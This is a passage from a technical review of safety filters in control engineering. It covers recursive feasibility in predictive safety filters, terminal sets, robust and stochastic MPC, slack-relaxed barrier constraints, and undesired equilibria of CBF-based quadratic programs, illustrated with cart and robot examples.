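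If we now require every plan to end at rest, the filter rejects the first state, because the cart can lose only 0.5 metres per second of speed in half a second and so no plan from v = −2.5 qualifies. A longer horizon would not change this, because the cart would run out of distance before the 2.5 seconds it needs to stop. The filter cannot save a cart that starts in this state, but the operator at least learns of the problem before the run. A cart that starts with a valid plan to stop never gets into such a state, as the following proof shows.

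### The shifted plan

The proof requires a control-invariant terminal set within the state limits and a terminal controller that keeps the system in it. For a cart at rest in front of the wall, that controller sets a = 0.

Suppose that at one step the filter has found inputs u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that lead from the current state through x₁, x₂, … to x_N, and that x_N lies in the terminal set. A plan for the next step then takes three moves to build:

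1. Drop u₀, which the machine has just applied. If the model is exact, the machine is now at x₁, as predicted.
2. Shift the remaining inputs forward by one step. They lead from x₁ to x_N as before. They met every constraint in the old problem, so they meet every constraint in the new one, provided the constraints have not changed.
3. Append the input that the terminal controller prescribes at x_N. If the terminal set is truly control-invariant, this input is permitted and the new plan also ends in the terminal set.

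The new problem therefore has at least one solution, and the same argument applies at every later step. The filter can use a different plan from the shifted one if the solver finds one closer to the new nominal command. That command appears only in the objective, so the proof holds however the command changes between steps.

In the earlier example with a four-step horizon, the cart's plan was one step of acceleration toward the wall and three of full braking. After the first step, the shifted plan is the three braking steps followed by one step of zero acceleration, and the cart comes to rest in the same place as under the original plan.

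*A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) checks, in continuous time, that a mobile robot among obstacles with a feasible plan now will also have one at the next step. The old plan's feasibility carries over to the new plan except in the last sampling interval, which is the only place the terminal set is needed.

### Large, small and learned terminal sets

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out that a terminal set can be small and simple because planning enlarges the region from which the filter can certify safety. Designers often choose a small region around a resting point, within which a linear feedback controller works. Lee warns that for a nonlinear robot, the designer must verify the set's invariance on the nonlinear model, not only on its linear approximation.

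A small terminal set reduces performance, though. With a horizon of half a second and plans that must end at rest, the filter accepts no speed above 0.5 metres per second, even a hundred metres from the wall. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off for a simulated robot arm. Without a terminal constraint, almost 70 percent of the tests with a 15-step horizon failed. When every plan had to end at rest, no test failed, but the arm tracked its target less well.

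The best terminal set is the largest control-invariant one, which for the cart is the safe set defined by its stopping distance. With this set and the same half-second horizon, the filter still rejects the state p = 2, v = −2.5, because the best plan ends at 0.875 metres, where the cart needs 2 metres to stop. But it accepts the same speed wherever the cart has enough room to stop.

For most nonlinear machines, nobody can compute this set exactly, so engineers approximate it, often with a neural network. If the approximation includes states from which a collision is unavoidable, the filter can fail in the same way as the one without a terminal condition. Derajić's networks learn only a nonnegative correction, which the filter subtracts from the measured distance to the obstacles. The learned set therefore never includes a state inside a known obstacle, however wrong the network is. But the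 network can still underestimate the distance a moving robot needs to stop, and Derajić does not claim recursive feasibility for the learned sets.

An approximation that contains only safe states is not enough, because part of a control-invariant set need not be control-invariant. For example, the cart cannot stay among the safe states in which it moves toward the wall at a speed between 1 and 2, since it must eventually slow to below 1 or hit the wall. With these states as the terminal set, step 3 of the proof fails, and the problem can become infeasible while the cart is still able to stop. This cart is in a much better position than the first one because a fallback can still work, and the safe-abort procedure of Lunardi and colleagues relies on this. Another common response is to add a slack variable to the terminal constraint, which lets the solver return an answer again but does not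 restore the guarantee.

Safety margins help in practice. In *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control*, Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues (2025) simulated a three-joint arm using a learned set that they shrank by an adjustable margin. Raising the margin from 2 to 15 percent cut the share of failed runs from 13.4 to 1.8 percent. The result covers only one arm and one task, and it does not show that the set is invariant.

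Researchers have also tried to prove recursive feasibility from a weaker property, which lets the state leave the safe set as long as it can return within N steps. The planner requires one planned state to lie in the set and moves this requirement one step closer at each solve, until it finds a plan that ends in the set again. Lunardi and colleagues report that their original proof wrongly assumed that this planned state stays the same from solve to solve. Each solve may choose a different one, possibly one from which the return takes longer. Their corrected theorem requires that, from every state in the set, the system can be back in the set after the same number of steps, which is at most N.

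### When the constraints change

Step 2 of the proof fails if a new obstacle appears. If someone puts a box on the track 0.4 metres ahead of a cart that needs 0.5 metres to stop, the old plan runs through the box and no other plan avoids it.

Derajić therefore assumes that the robot always first sees an obstacle from far enough away to avoid it. No safety function can guarantee this, because it depends on the sensors and the speed. A cart that sees 2 metres ahead, for example, must travel at no more than 2 metres per second. Even this assumption is not quite sufficient, because the robot may be able to avoid the new obstacle and the old ones separately but not together, like the robot between two walls in the earlier example. Derajić concludes that the filter must check after each update whether the current state is in the new safe set, or the designer must add a margin in advance.

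*Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments* (2020) proves recursive feasibility with obstacles unknown at the start. Its assumptions ensure that a plan made now, if continued indefinitely, still satisfies the constraints after later observations update them. A cart on a track could achieve this by treating the limit of its view as a wall, as long as nothing enters the stretch of track it has already seen.

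### Disturbances, margins and tubes

Step 1 needs an exact model, and near the boundary a very small error can break it. At p = 0.5 and v = −1, the cart's only plan is to brake fully until it touches the wall. Suppose the brakes deliver 0.9 instead of 1 for a tenth of a second. The cart is then 0.4045 metres from the wall but needs 0.4141 metres to stop, so the next problem is infeasible.

Robust MPC is designed to handle every disturbance up to a stated size. In tube MPC, the planner computes a path for an undisturbed machine, and a feedback controller keeps the real machine within a fixed distance of that path, in a region called the tube. The planner tightens its constraints to leave room for the tube and the feedback. For the cart, it might plan with accelerations between −0.8 and 0.8, reserve the rest for feedback, and keep the path at least 0.1 metres from the wall. At a speed of 1,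 the cart then needs 0.725 metres of space before the wall instead of 0.5.

The shifted plan works again because a new path may start at any point whose tube contains the machine. The point the old plan predicted is one of these, even though the machine is not exactly there.

This protection depends on a correct bound on the disturbance, because the theorem in *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) covers every disturbance within its bound but no larger ones. The theorem also gives a limit on the total input, including the feedback. If that limit exceeds what the actuators can deliver, the designer has to verify separately that they never saturate.

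A generous bound can also make the problem infeasible from the start, even though the margin it sets is meant to preserve feasibility. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) notes that an overly conservative margin can leave the tightened set empty. For example, a robot 0.6 metres wide fits through a corridor 1 metre wide, but not if it must also keep 0.25 metres from each wall.

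When the model comes from data, the designer needs further assumptions. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) proves that its filter stays feasible if a robust terminal set exists and the model's predicted uncertainty at the end of each plan stays below a limit, which the filter enforces as a constraint. In *Data-Driven Tube-Based Zonotopic Predictive Control With Nonconvex Layered Terminal Sets* (2026), the terminal set is invariant for a sample of possible models, so the shifted plan is guaranteed to work only at a chosen confidence level. A smaller terminal set gives a deterministic guarantee, but fewer states can reach it.

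### Longer horizons and faster substitutes

A long enough horizon can make the terminal set unnecessary. If the cart's top speed is 2.5, a horizon slightly longer than 2.5 seconds is enough, because a plan that avoids the wall for that long proves that the cart can stop. But for a complicated robot, the required length is usually unknown, and each added step makes the problem slower to solve.

In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) use the cost in place of a terminal constraint. Their planner minimizes the cost of N steps plus λ times the cost of M further steps. They assume a region Ω around the target, made up of the states whose optimal M-step cost is at most β. Within Ω, replanning must reduce the optimal M-step cost at every step by at least a fraction α of that step's cost. The weight λ must be at least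 1/α.

Let d be the minimum cost of one step outside Ω. Perez and colleagues show that if an optimal plan is outside Ω after N steps, it was also outside Ω at every earlier step, so its total cost exceeds Nd + λβ. From any state whose optimal cost is at most Nd + λβ, the optimal plan must therefore reach Ω, even though no constraint requires it. The problem stays feasible throughout this set of states, and a larger λ enlarges the set.

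The argument depends on a cost function that grows with the distance from a target. It therefore suits MPC as a main controller better than it suits a safety filter, whose cost function measures only the change to the nominal command. In the first cart example, the cost function did not penalize racing toward the wall.

Other researchers replace the large online problem with a faster one and prove that it stays feasible. In *Safe-by-Design*, Olucak, de Oliveira and Cunis (2025) shrink the horizon to an instant. This leaves a small QP with a barrier condition, much like a barrier filter, which has a solution at every state in a precomputed set. The proof assumes that some continuous controller can keep the system in this set while reducing a precomputed cost function fast enough. Finding such a set and cost function is difficult. Olucak and colleagues searched for polynomials that satisfy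 the conditions and tested the result on simulated spacecraft maneuvers.

*Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (Castellano, Pan and Mallada, 2025) replaces online optimization with MPC solutions computed and stored in advance. The controller applies the stored input of a suitable nearby state, which is 100 to 1,000 times faster than ordinary MPC. Because the stored state may differ from the real one, the method tightens the state limits by a distance ε when computing the solutions. If one step magnifies differences between states by at most a factor L, having a stored state within ε/L of every possible state is enough to ensure feasibility.

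The number of stored states grows very quickly with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 values for each of six variables has a trillion points. The tightened problem must be feasible from every state within the original limits, so the machine must be able to move a distance ε inside those limits in one step. The cart cannot do this even if the limits describe its largest safe set, because full braking from the boundary of that set only keeps it on the boundary.

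### Noise without a bound

Tubes require a limit on the size of the disturbance, which many standard noise models, including the Gaussian distribution, don't have. Suppose the cart stands a metre from the wall and random pushes change its velocity. A push that sends the cart toward the wall at 1.5 metres per second makes a collision unavoidable. If such a push has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each step, then at ten steps per second one occurs about every 28 hours on average.

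Stochastic MPC accepts a small probability of constraint violation. Lee cautions that a probability limit for one planned step does not cover the whole plan or indefinite operation. It also does not ensure that the next problem is feasible. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) calls recursive feasibility generally unattainable under unbounded noise, so it restricts the noise to a bounded set. It still needs additional constraints, because a plan that meets its constraints only with a certain probability may leave the next problem without a solution.

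*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) shows that, even with unbounded noise, the probability of ever violating a constraint can stay below a chosen level if, for example, the variance of the noise decays fast enough. But this probability is calculated at the start of the run, so it does not guarantee that the problem will be feasible at whatever state the machine later reaches.

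Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, center their argument on this distinction. When the measured state is infeasible, some stochastic schemes plan from a fictitious one, such as the state that the previous plan predicted. The problem is then always feasible, but the guarantee is based on what was known at the start. Fiacchini and colleagues compare this to a driver who keeps driving on a punctured tire because a flat was unlikely when the trip began. They also consider it inconsistent, since the same schemes would reject that measured state if the run started there.

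The objection is persuasive for a safety layer, which must protect the machine in its actual state. Fiacchini and colleagues accept that a guarantee based on the measured state may be impossible under unbounded noise. They plan from that state anyway and enlarge the constraints by the smallest factor that makes the problem solvable. For linear systems, they prove that the expected need for enlargement vanishes over time, but while the constraints are enlarged, the plan may violate the original limits.

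## Relaxing the constraints so that an answer always exists

Instead of a common factor like that of Fiacchini and colleagues, most designers use a slack variable, an extra number that the solver may raise to loosen a constraint, at a price in the cost. In a barrier filter the condition becomes

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)) − s, with s ≥ 0,

and the cost gains a term such as ρs, where ρ is a positive weight. The input limits stay hard, because no price makes a motor stronger. A large enough s satisfies the condition under any input, so the relaxed problem always has a solution.

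Premise 1 now holds, but it no longer implies safety. With α(h) = h, if the slack never exceeds a bound δ, then h stays above −δ. For the cart, δ = 0.02 would limit the speed at which it can touch the wall to 0.2 metres per second. If nobody can bound the slack in advance, the relaxed constraint guarantees nothing about where the cart ends up.

### How high the price must be

Take again the cart at p = 1 and v = −1, where the main controller insists on an acceleration of −1 and the barrier condition requires at least 0.5. With u for the acceleration and b for the required value, the relaxed problem is

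minimize ½(u + 1)² + ρs, subject to u + s ≥ b, s ≥ 0 and −1 ≤ u ≤ 1.

When u is below b, the slack is b − u. Raising u adds u + 1 per unit to the objective and lowers the slack penalty by ρ per unit, so the solver raises u until u + 1 = ρ or the violation is gone. For b = 0.5, the slack is zero only if ρ is at least 1.5. At ρ = 1, the solver stops at u = 0 with a violation of 0.5, even though a permitted input satisfies the original condition.

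A penalty is exact if the relaxed problem has the same solution as the original whenever the original has one. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* notes that in convex problems a linear penalty is exact once its weight is large enough. The threshold depends on the constraint's multiplier, which is the rate at which the optimal cost rises as the constraint tightens. Here the multiplier is 1.5. In *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026) prove that for a predictive controller in which one slack loosens many constraints, the weight must exceed the sum of their multipliers.

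A quadratic penalty, ½ρs², is not exact at any weight. As s shrinks, reducing it further lowers the penalty by less, so the solver always leaves some violation, here s = 1.5/(1 + ρ). The table gives the remaining violation for b = 0.5 and for b = 1.4, the value the condition requires when the cart is 0.1 metres from the wall at the same speed.

| Weight ρ | b = 0.5, linear | b = 0.5, quadratic | b = 1.4, linear | b = 1.4, quadratic |
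|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

For b = 1.4, no weight removes the violation, because even full braking falls 0.4 short. A high weight can at most make the filter brake fully.

Too low a weight can cause a crash that the hard constraint would have prevented. At ρ = 1 and p = 1, the filter commands u = 0, so the cart keeps its speed. The required braking grows as the wall gets closer, but the solver still stops where u + 1 = ρ, so the cart hits the wall at 1 metre per second.

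A weight that is exact at one state may also be too low at another. Braking changes h less when the cart is slow, so the threshold for the cart is the sum of 1 and the required acceleration, divided by the speed. This threshold grows without limit as the cart slows to a stop at the wall. With ρ = 10 and a main controller that keeps pushing, the cart touches the wall at about 0.1 metres per second.

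Very high weights make the problem harder to solve. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (Gracia, Krupa and colleagues, 2025) measured this on an industrial controller connected to a simulated chemical reactor, with 1,156 experiments for each setting. Tripling the weight left the share of runs without a violation at 96.9 percent but raised the peak number of solver iterations, taken from the fifth-worst run, from 177 to 637. Tightening the limits in advance worked better. With the lower weight and suitable margins, 99.5 percent of runs had no violation and the peak was 246 iterations. But the margins also kept the reactor from reaching some of its targets.

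Quadratic penalties remain common. *V-OCBF* (2025), which learns a barrier function from recorded data, uses one and reports that the slack stayed close to zero throughout its experiments. This result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a quadratic penalty leaves some slack whenever the filter has to correct a command, even if the problem without slack has a solution.

### Letting the margin shrink faster

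Some relaxations loosen only part of the barrier condition. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility*, let the solver choose how fast h may fall. Their condition is

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −ω α(h(x)),

where ω is a new variable, and the cost includes a penalty on its distance from a preferred value, usually 1. When h is positive, a large enough ω makes the right side as negative as necessary. Their theorem states that if the permitted inputs form a convex set, the problem has exactly one solution at every state with h > 0. At h = 0 the factor multiplies zero, so the requirement that h must not decrease there stays hard.

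The theorem guarantees that the problem is feasible at a given moment, but not that it will stay feasible. Suppose the cart moves toward the wall at speed 2 from p = 1.1, and the filter uses the second-order candidate ψ = v + 2p from the earlier example. The cart needs 2 metres to stop, so it will crash. The original condition requires a braking rate of 3.6, but with ω = 7.5, full braking satisfies the relaxed condition. About 0.07 seconds later, ψ reaches zero and the problem becomes infeasible.

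Zeng and colleagues state that being able to solve the problem at each state with h > 0 does not guarantee that it will remain feasible or that the system will remain safe. For both, the system must start in a set that is invariant under this particular filter. Such a set depends on the weight on ω and is usually intractable to compute.

Their cruise-control simulations show both outcomes. A car started 100 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 16 metres per second, with the same braking limit and following distance as in Agrawal and Panagou's example. At initial speeds of 26 and 28 metres per second, the original and relaxed filters behaved alike. At 30 and 32, the original QP became infeasible, while the relaxed filter, with a weight of 10⁸ on ω, kept the car safe. The car could evidently still brake in time, so the chosen α caused the infeasibility. But when Zeng and colleagues lowered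 the weight to 100, the car starting at 32 metres per second left the safe set after about four seconds. A low weight on ω lets the car use up its safety margin early, before the brakes reach their limit.

*Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) uses a more limited relaxation. It requires the barrier value at the next sampling time to stay at or above a nonnegative lower bound, which is scaled by a factor between 0 and 1. Even when the factor is zero, the barrier value must be nonnegative, so the proof of invariance still holds. However, the optimization problem is still infeasible when no permitted input keeps that value nonnegative.

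### Deciding in advance which limits give way

A car approaching a pedestrian has to obey several limits, and some matter more than others. Exceeding the limit on position can injure someone, which is worse than the discomfort passengers feel when the car exceeds its limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

When each constraint has its own slack, the weights determine which constraint the optimizer relaxes. In *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems*, Quan, Jeddi and colleagues (2025) tried two sets of weights on the same braking scenario. One set mostly relaxed the jerk limit, and the other mostly relaxed the acceleration limit. They conclude that tuning the weights gives some control over the order in which constraints are relaxed but cannot guarantee a strict order, and that tuning gets harder with each added slack.

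Their own planner keeps the collision constraint hard and relaxes only the limits on a ranked list. In the example, it relaxes the jerk limit first, and the acceleration limit as well only if that is not enough. Finding the necessary relaxation requires solving an extra optimization problem at every step, so they train neural networks to predict how much relaxation is needed and whether each option is feasible.

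Quan and colleagues prove safety after redefining it. A controller now counts as safe if it never violates the collision constraint and never exceeds the other limits by more than a stated maximum. The theorem requires:

- a feasible problem at the start;
- a set of states, here standing still, in which the car can remain safely;
- a bound on the error of the network that predicts the relaxation;
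- a bound on how much the predicted position of the pedestrian can change between steps.

If the pedestrian moves more abruptly than the last bound allows, the algorithm reports failure and stops, so even this relaxed planner does not always have an answer.

In the simulation, the predicted position of the pedestrian jumped a metre closer at 2.5 seconds. Relaxing the jerk limit was not enough, so the planner relaxed both limits, returned to relaxing jerk alone at about 3.6 seconds, and stopped the car in time. This result comes from a single scenario. The method also works only if the planner's ordinary braking limit is gentler than what the brakes can deliver, because relaxing the limit does not increase the tires' grip.

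### Breaking the limits and returning

Predictive filters can treat a violation as temporary. In the simplest soft-constrained version, the filter solves two problems at each step. It first finds the smallest constraint slack that allows a plan, then finds the command closest to the nominal one that needs no more slack than that. When the hard-constrained problem has a solution, the slack is zero and the filter behaves as it would without the relaxation.

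Outside that region, though, the soft filter is not guaranteed to bring the system back, as Wabersich and Zeilinger explain in their 2021 paper on predictive control barrier functions. If a plan violates a limit by 0.2 at its fifth step, then one step later the shifted plan has the same violation at its fourth step. The total violation has not fallen, so the usual proof that the system eventually returns does not work.

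They change the first problem in two ways. Let c(x) ≤ 0 be the state constraint and ξᵢ the slack at planned step i. The constraint becomes

c(xᵢ) ≤ −Δᵢ + ξᵢ, with 0 = Δ₀ < Δ₁ < Δ₂ < …

The limits are thus tighter for later parts of the plan. In one example, each Δ exceeds the previous one by 0.005. When a planned state moves one step earlier in the shifted plan, its limit loosens by 0.005, so a slack of 0.2 falls to 0.195.

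The other change concerns plans that cannot reach the terminal set within the horizon. Wabersich and Zeilinger describe that set with a function h_f that is positive outside it, the opposite of the sign convention used so far. On a larger region around the set, some permitted input must always reduce h_f. A plan that ends outside the set incurs a penalty weighted by α_f, which must be large enough for a reduction in h_f to outweigh any new violation at the end of the plan.

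Let H(x) be the smallest total penalty from state x, and let γ be a level such that h_f can be reduced wherever it lies between 0 and γ. By the theorem, the system converges from every state with H(x) ≤ α_f γ to the set where H = 0, and stays there once inside. In this set, plans satisfy all the tightened limits, so the hard filter has a solution again. This is why H is called a predictive control barrier function.

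The input limits stay hard throughout, while the system may violate the state limits and return to them later. The theorem does not bound how long this return takes, because convergence may take infinitely long. It does imply that the violation never exceeds the initial value of H, but that value can be large. The theorem also assumes an exact model and no further disturbances. From states where H is too high for the theorem to apply, the optimization problem still has a solution, but a return to the state limits is not guaranteed.

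Such a recovery is useful only if the system can violate the constraint and still return. The cart that starts at p = 0.5 and v = −1.2 overshoots p = 0 by 22 centimetres before coming back, which is possible if p = 0 is a line painted on the floor. If p = 0 is a wall, the cart crashes into it and cannot carry out the return that the model predicts.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's car example is of the first kind. A simulated car with a target speed of 5 metres per second had to stay within 2 metres of the lane's centre. They started the car at the extreme points of the region covered by the theorem, and every run they show converged to the safe set.

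Solving two predictive problems at each step takes time. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (Didier and Zeilinger, 2024) replaces H with a learned approximation, so the filter has to look only one step ahead. The paper also extends the theorem to disturbances and approximation errors. The system then ends up within some distance of the safe set instead of converging exactly to it, and this distance grows with the size of the errors.

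### Does a soft constraint still guarantee anything?

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds heavily penalized slack variables to its filter to prevent numerical failure, but limits its theoretical safety claims to cases where the slack is zero or has an explicit bound. Its experiments report how often and how much the filter used slack separately from how often the system violated its limits. Didier and Zeilinger likewise write that, with ordinary softening, the theoretical properties generally no longer hold once the system violates its constraints.

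Zieglmeier and colleagues disagree. Their controller predicts from recorded data and guarantees, with high confidence, that a randomly sampled prediction error will rarely push the planned output over its limits. They argue that slack "never invalidates the probabilistic certificate" because, when the slack is positive, the same guarantee holds for the enlarged limits instead of the original ones.

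The mathematics is correct, but the solver sets new enlarged limits at every step, and nothing bounds them beforehand. An operator who needs to know today whether a tank will overflow tomorrow learns little from a guarantee about whatever level turns out to be achievable. For the same reason, their proof of recursive feasibility establishes less than the proofs in the previous section, because the relaxed problem has a solution from any starting point, including one far outside the original limits. Zieglmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the classical results differ by preserving the original constraints.

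The practical case for softening is stronger. An infeasible problem yields no command at all, and as Gracia and colleagues point out, the system then needs an auxiliary controller. Shayan, Izadi and Faieghi (2026), in *Robust Integrated Planning and Control for Quadrotors in Dynamic Environments via NMPC*, compared three predictive controllers on a quadrotor. One constrained only the distance to obstacles, another imposed barrier conditions as hard constraints, and the third put the barrier conditions into the cost as a steep exponential penalty. In simulation, the results were:

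| Controller | Two fixed obstacles | One moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Distance constraint | completed, closest approach 0.73 m | collision |
| Hard barrier constraint | infeasible after 31.45 s | infeasible after 12.42 s |
| Barrier penalty | completed, closest approach 0.87 m | completed, closest approach 0.68 m |

With the hard constraint, the quadrotor oscillated more and more as it neared the first obstacle, and its commands repeatedly hit the input limits. On the real quadrotor, every trial with the hard constraint failed. The penalty version avoided every collision, including with a swinging box, and flew safely in wind from two fans.

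The experiment shows that a penalty can outperform a hard constraint that conflicts with the input limits. Shayan and colleagues never verified that their barrier function was compatible with those limits, so the experiment does not show that a penalty would outperform a valid CBF. They also gave the hard-constrained version no fallback for when it became infeasible. They concede that their design relaxes the hard guarantee, since the penalty competes with the cost of straying from the planned route.

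*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, and soft ones for preferences, for training in simulation and for violations that the system can recover from, such as going slightly too fast. But a hard constraint doesn't make a collision avoidable. When the cart can no longer stop, full braking still reduces the speed of impact. A soft filter with a high weight commands full braking, whereas a hard filter returns no command, so the outcome depends on the fallback.

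With an exact penalty whose weight is above the threshold, the slack is positive only when the hard problem has no solution. The filter still returns a command in that case, and the positive slack can trigger an alarm or a switch to a backup controller. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the size of the slack to balance performance against safety. However, its penalty is quadratic, so the slack is also positive when the filter corrects a command that it could have corrected under a hard constraint.

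## When the system stays safe but gets stuck

Each failure so far began when one of the five premises did not hold. Even when all five hold, a robot can stop in front of an obstacle and stay there.

### A disc between the robot and its goal

Suppose a robot moves in a two-dimensional plane and its command sets its velocity. Its goal is the origin, and a round obstacle of radius 1 meter, centered at (2, 0), lies in the way. The barrier function is h = ‖x − (2, 0)‖² − 1, where x is the robot's position. The main controller's nominal command is −x, which drives the robot straight toward the goal and slows it smoothly as it arrives.

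At (3, 0) the robot touches the obstacle on the side away from the goal. The nominal command is (−3, 0), straight into the disc. Since h = 0, the barrier condition requires the first component of the command to be at least 0, so the filter outputs (0, 0), the nearest command that meets the condition. The robot could start going around the obstacle with (0, 1), which also meets the condition, but that command differs from the nominal one by 3.16, while (0, 0) differs by only 3. The robot therefore stays where it is, and the filter outputs zero again at the next step. The point (3, 0) is an undesired equilibrium, a state other than the goal at which the filtered system comes to rest.

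The system gets stuck at (3, 0) because the filter corrects one command at a time, and no single correction there can move it toward the goal. The solver is not caught in a local minimum, because the QP is convex and has only one solution.

Whether the rest point matters depends on what happens near it. Let θ be the robot's angle around the disc, with θ = 0 at (3, 0). On the edge, the filter removes the part of the nominal command that points into the disc and keeps the part along the edge, so

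θ′ = 2 sin θ.

Any deviation from zero grows. The rest point is a saddle, which attracts the system toward the disc and repels it along the edge. A robot that starts one degree off slides around the disc and, after about 2.6 seconds, leaves the edge at 120 degrees, where the straight line to the goal is clear. In practice, sensor noise would free a robot stuck at the rest point.

Now suppose the main controller corrects the second coordinate four times as strongly, with the nominal command (−x₁, −4x₂). Without the obstacle, this controller also reaches the goal from everywhere. On the edge of the disc, however,

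θ′ = sin θ (2 − 3 cos θ),

which is close to −θ when θ is small. The table gives θ′ in radians per second for both controllers.

| Angle θ | Nominal command −x | Nominal command (−x₁, −4x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.35 | −0.17 |
| 30° | 1.00 | −0.30 |
| 48.2° | 1.49 | 0 |
| 60° | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| 90° | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With the second controller, a robot on the edge within 48 degrees of the rest point slides back to it, so a push would have to move the robot 84 centimetres along the edge to free it. Robots that start far away can end up there too. From (6, 5), a robot using the first controller passes the disc without touching it, but the second controller reduces x₂ so quickly that the robot arrives behind the disc and stops at (3, 0).

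### Which rest points trap the system

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed that this kind of trap can occur even in a linear system with one convex obstacle. Instead of a nominal command, their controller uses a control Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and which some input can always reduce. The QP computes a small input that reduces V at a set rate and satisfies the barrier condition. Only the requirement on V has a slack variable, so when the two conflict, the controller gives up progress toward the goal to satisfy the barrier condition.

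Their stability theorem covers a robot with velocity control and a convex V. At a rest point on the boundary, the gradients of V and h are parallel, so ∇V = c∇h for some number c ≥ 0. The rest point is asymptotically stable, meaning that it captures all nearby states, if

H_V − cH_h

is positive definite, where H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Along the boundary, it means that V has a local minimum at the rest point, so the robot would first have to increase V to get around the obstacle.

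For the disc, the second controller follows the downhill direction of V = ½(x₁² + 4x₂²). Along the edge, the difference is 1 − 3 = −2 for the first controller and 4 − 3 = 1 for the second, which are the rates from the equations for θ with their signs reversed. Across the edge, the difference is −2 for both, so the full condition fails even for the trap. But only the direction along the edge matters, because the barrier condition already governs motion across it. The same holds for the example of Reis and colleagues, in which a trajectory starting at (4, 4), far from the obstacle, never reached the goal.

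Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, located every equilibrium of the same controller, assuming only that V and h are valid. All of them lie in the safe set, either on its boundary, where the barrier condition is active, or in its interior, where the system's own drift balances the input that reduces V. The positions of the interior equilibria depend on the penalty weight p on the slack. For a robot that drifts away from the goal under ẋ = x + u, they lie √(2/p) from the goal, so the robot stops about 1.4 metres short with p = 1 and still 10 centimetres short with p = 200. In another of the paper's examples, any p below about 0.152 removes the interior equilibria, but the trajectories simulated with p = 0.1 ended at two equilibria on the boundary instead.

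A safety filter with a nominal command has a simpler structure. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the nominal controller alone brings every state to the goal, that the goal lies inside the safe set, and that some input always satisfies the barrier condition with some margin. Undesired equilibria then occur exactly at the boundary points where the nominal motion points out of the safe set and the filter's correction cancels it completely.

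For a given safe set, changing h or α doesn't move these points. Changing α also doesn't affect whether they are stable, since α only sets how fast the system approaches the boundary. Raising the gain therefore won't stop a robot from getting stuck in front of an obstacle, and will make it get stuck sooner.

Mestres and colleagues also count the undesired equilibria in the plane. If there is one bounded obstacle and every undesired equilibrium is either a saddle or asymptotically stable, their number is odd, with one more saddle than stable points. The disc fits this rule, since it has one saddle with the first controller, and a stable point at 0 degrees and saddles at 48.2 degrees on either side with the second. If the safe set is bounded and connected, the number is even and may be zero.

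Retuning can't, in general, remove every rest point an obstacle creates. Robots that start slightly above the line through the goal and the center of a disc-shaped obstacle pass above the disc, and those that start slightly below pass below. If the controller depends continuously on the state, there must be a state in between from which the robot does neither. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) reports that the best result for a linear nominal controller is therefore a single saddle. The paper trains the nominal controller with the filter in place. Before training, a stable rest point on the obstacle captured some trajectories, but after training, every trajectory shown reached the goal.

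### Going in circles

A stuck system can keep moving in a limit cycle, a closed path that it repeats forever. For systems with two state variables, Mestres and colleagues prove that a steep enough linear α rules out limit cycles in the safe set if the unsafe region has finitely many pieces. This result does not extend to three state variables. In their counterexample, the obstacle is a ball, and the nominal motion spirals toward the line through the ball's center and the goal. One path circles the far side of the ball about every 6.3 seconds, whatever h and α the designer chooses for that ball.

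A calculation like the one for the disc shows that this loop repels nearby trajectories. Robots outside it get past the ball, and robots inside it stop at the point farthest from the goal, so the loop plays the same role as the two saddles at 48 degrees. Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, found a loop that attracts trajectories instead. Their three-variable system is stable whether the filter is permanently off or permanently on, and the goal is its only equilibrium. Yet switching between the two modes drove every trajectory they computed into a lasting oscillation, except those starting in a narrow region around the goal.

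### Two robots face to face

Two robots can block each other in the same way. Suppose they must stay at least 1 metre apart while swapping sides, one heading for (2, 0) and the other for (−2, 0). They meet at (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), where each nominal command points at the other robot. A filter that corrects both commands together with the smallest total change outputs zero for both, leaving the robots deadlocked.

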